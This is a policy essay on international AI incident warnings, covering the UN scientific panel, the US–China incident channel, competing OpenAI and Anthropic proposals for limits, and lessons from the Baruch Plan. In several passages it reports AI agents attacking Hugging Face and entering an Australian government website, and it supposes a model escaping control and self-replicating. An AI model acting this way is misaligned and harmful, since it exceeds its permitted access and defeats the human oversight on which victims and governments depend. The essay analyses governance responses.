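Secretary-General António Guterres has said the panel and the Dialogue are meant to connect science with policy, let every country take part and reduce fragmentation (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). This work is useful before and after an emergency. The panel could define what counts as an AI incident, and the Dialogue could get governments used to a reporting form. A duty desk would need a separate mandate, staff and money.

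Even this limited arrangement met American opposition. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote suggests that Washington would not welcome a UN emergency office. It also shows that the Assembly can set up a body over American objections, but an AI warning system would depend more on American developers' cooperation than a scientific report does, and would be much less useful if they ignored it.

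On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. He said they should then work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also said that companies must be accountable, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

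Independent oversight is the part the United States is most likely to reject. Overseers would be valuable because they could discover that a developer had concealed a loss of control, but they would also be foreigners reading the secrets of the country's most important companies. Guterres's framework is broader than an emergency channel and harder to agree on, so the channel may be delayed for a long time if it depends on the framework.

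Guterres's second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will decide how hard to press the proposal. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto that recommendation. In 1996 the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members supported him. Anyone who wants the job, or wants to keep it, therefore has a reason not to press for a channel that the United States or China strongly opposes.

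### The US–China incident channel

Before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, their governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents "that rise to a national security level", in the words of Arab News. Hürriyet Daily News reported that, at the meeting, Xi called for stronger communication and said both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control.

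The next day, the United States announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange was due by November, Axios reported. China's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Unlike the difference in names, a disagreement about what counts as an incident would do harm, because each government might honestly think it had nothing to report.

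National security is a poor threshold for early warnings. An American official could reasonably have decided that the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took little private data, didn't concern China. The loss-of-control trigger that Gomez and colleagues proposed would work better for the channel, because it doesn't depend on visible damage.

Somebody also has to operate the channel. A diplomat who answers the phone may not know which company to call, and an engineer at a testing centre may be unable to reach the president. China, where several agencies share oversight of AI, has a similar problem. Each government's point of contact would need a technical expert and a senior official on every shift, and its phone number should stay the same even if the government reorganised its agencies.

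The third gap is the response time. China let an American defence call go unanswered in 2023, so a promise to communicate isn't enough. The two governments could set separate deadlines for acknowledging a call, perhaps 30 minutes, and for answering it fully, which might take a day. The duty officer would need standing permission to acknowledge calls even during a dispute between the two countries. Regular test calls would show whether officers could use that permission in practice. Lee and Hedlin's warning about missing information still applies, because an officer who answers in five minutes may have nothing to say if the developer hasn't told anyone.

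An agreement between two powers can grow into a wider one. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and more than 100 countries eventually signed it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a larger conference in Geneva. Other governments won changes, and most countries joined. The Center on International Cooperation similarly thinks separate efforts on AI, including the US–China deal, might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes.

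Other agreements stayed between two countries. Washington and Moscow accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents in 1971, but it never extended to all nuclear powers, and the two had little reason to extend it. The US–China channel could also stay bilateral, because two governments can keep an embarrassing incident secret more easily than 193 can. Washington and Beijing may also each value having information about AI that their allies have to ask for.

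A US–China channel would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June. Nobody would have had a reason to call Beijing about an American developer and an Australian victim. Ireland, Singapore and Brazil would be in a similar position if a Californian model reached their servers. They would depend on Washington to tell them separately, or on Beijing to pass on what it had heard.

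Separate lines between every pair of countries would not solve this. Connecting n countries this way takes n(n − 1)/2 lines, which is 190 for twenty countries and 18,528 for all 193 UN members. With a central relay, each country needs only one line. The relay would be a good addition to direct lines between the countries that deal with each other most.

The US–China channel could therefore feed a UN one and still stay private. Washington and Beijing could speak first, then send the UN desk a short technical notice with the suspect addresses, the recommended precautions and a time for the next update. They could leave out the developer's name for a day if naming it would delay the notice. But both governments would need to promise this in advance, because in a crisis each would find reasons to wait. To press for that promise, other countries could cite Fu's complaint about exclusive technology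 blocs, which China would find hard to reconcile with sharing AI warnings only with the United States.

### Who should set and enforce the limits?

On 30 November Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published competing answers to the related question of how far AI development should go before somebody stops it, which the Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI compares. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Amodei thinks self-regulation is inadequate and wants a law.

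| Question | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | AI laboratories, by agreement | The law |
| Who checks? | Not specified | Public agencies or licensed outside testers |
| What happens at a limit? | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | The testers can block training or deployment |
| Is there a waiting period? | None specified | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to develop its successor |

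OpenAI would measure the limits partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces that actually appear, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)). A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely options.

The measure is attractive because it is a single number and tends to fall as models improve. But it depends on how the developer divides the text. Suppose one model predicts whole words and gives each correct word a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity is 16. Another splits every word into two pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, even though it gives the whole word the same probability (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16). Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,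 has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

OpenAI does have a good argument for shared limits. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it points out that a company that slows down alone can't know whether its rivals are doing the same. This is a reason to want a verifier, which OpenAI's proposal lacks. Without one, companies that agreed on limits would have to trust each other's numbers, and the most reckless company would have the most to gain from reporting false numbers.

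Amodei's proposal fills that gap but needs a government willing to carry it out. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told the Council that the United States intended to pursue "permissionless innovation" while balancing innovation and safety, and a public tester who could block training would make training subject to permission. If Congress did put the proposal into law, the testers would know the models before an emergency and could supply the technical half of the American duty desk. An agreement between laboratories could come sooner, but it would give a UN office no official contact and would not bind a company that refused to sign.

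### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Barrot, speaking in the Council, compared AI today with the start of the atomic age and argued that the world must regulate AI as it once had to regulate the atom. The comparison is good, but the first attempt to control the atom failed, and the veto was one of the main points of dispute.

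The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, license the rest and send inspectors anywhere. The United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, would stop making them and give them up once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

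Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, and then work out the controls. He refused any change to the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution supporting that approach, and in August 1949 it tested its own atomic bomb.

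The Soviet government had practical reasons to refuse. In 1946 the United States could count on a majority in almost any UN body, so without a veto Moscow would have had to accept decisions made largely by countries friendly to the United States. Inspectors would have travelled through the Soviet Union, a closed country, while the Americans still had their bombs. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work before learning what American scientists already knew.

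The United States was hardly more willing than the Soviet Union to be outvoted on matters other than atomic weapons. Its negotiators had insisted on a veto when they designed the UN, and Cordell Hull, then secretary of state, recalled that his government would not have stayed in the organisation a day without one. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over the most important weapon in the world, although Americans considered a veto essential for themselves.

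Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any form of international control, so the veto clause may not have been decisive. Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought the clause achieved nothing. Whatever the voting rules, if a great power broke the agreement, the others could stop it only by going to war or threatening to. Similarly, if the UN ordered a data centre in the United States or China to close, nobody could enforce the order against the government's will.

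The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it had the lead, though on terms that suited it. In 2026 it rejects international control of AI, and Trump told the Assembly that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. This makes agreement harder in one respect than it was in 1946, because supporters of a UN channel have to persuade the United States to accept limits on itself as well as persuade China to trust the arrangement. AI is also harder to inspect than uranium, which comes from mines and needs large plants to enrich it, whereas a stolen model fits on a few hard drives.

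The companies' complaint that they can't slow down alone resembles the quarrel over who disarms first. This problem hardly arises for warnings, because a government that reports an escaped model doesn't have to stop developing other models, dismantle anything or wait for its rival to go first. Reporting does reveal some secrets and may embarrass the government, but the 1986 notification convention shows that nuclear rivals could accept both while keeping their weapons and their vetoes.

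### Could a crisis change their minds?

Chatham House argues that a crisis could make agreement possible and that governments should prepare the necessary tools beforehand. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a similar point in July 2026, saying that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after the world had seen the harm (The Star, *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns*, 2026). The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* identifies agreement between Washington and Beijing as the obstacle, and adds that Cooper herself expected less from the United States.

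Hiroshima is a weak example for her argument. The world saw the harm in August 1945, and the most ambitious plan to control atomic weapons failed anyway. Later crises produced quicker results when governments had to give up less.

| Crisis | What followed | Time taken | What the major powers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan | Never agreed | Would have lost control of nuclear materials and the veto over punishment |
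| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline | About eight months | Almost nothing |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions | Five months | Some secrecy about civil accidents |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Council resolution 1373 | 17 days | Some freedom over domestic law, at American request |
| Coronavirus, January 2020 | Amended health regulations | More than four years | Little; WHO gained no power to give orders |
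| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | US–China incident channel | About ten weeks | Possibly some secrecy |

The incidents in the last row may not have led to the channel, since the two governments had other reasons to talk about AI. But the row fits the pattern, because a summer of frightening but limited incidents was followed by only a narrow channel, while Washington continued to reject global governance. A worse crisis might win support for stronger measures, particularly if it hurt both the United States and China. If it hurt only one of them, or if one suspected the other of releasing the AI on purpose, they might stop talking.

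One objection is that a fast crisis would leave no time to reach agreement. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 exceptionally quickly, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, but that would be too slow against software that spreads in hours. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 times as many after one day and 256 times as many after two. The AI would have reached every machine it could use before governments agreed on the wording.

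This objection is correct about negotiating during the emergency, but it strengthens the case for preparation. A draft resolution on rogue AI, with definitions and emergency measures already written, could save the Council days of argument, much as the IAEA's existing guidelines helped the drafters after Chernobyl. The draft would be most useful after a crisis that people survived and contained, when governments were frightened and still had time to prevent the next one. If the first serious loss of control is irreversible, governments will have no later negotiation in which to use the draft.

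Preparation is also difficult because the tools that would matter most in the first hours, such as binding duties to isolate machines, need consent that governments are withholding until a crisis. But willing countries could act now, without an American or Chinese vote in the Security Council, to agree on a message format, exchange telephone numbers, rehearse with the same scenarios and sign agreements that would let them share confidential reports.

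Without the United States and China, the contact list would lack the governments of most leading developers. The US–China channel may help solve this problem. For it to work, each government will have to name an office that answers at any hour, and both could share that office's number with a UN duty desk without giving up their vetoes or revealing secrets.
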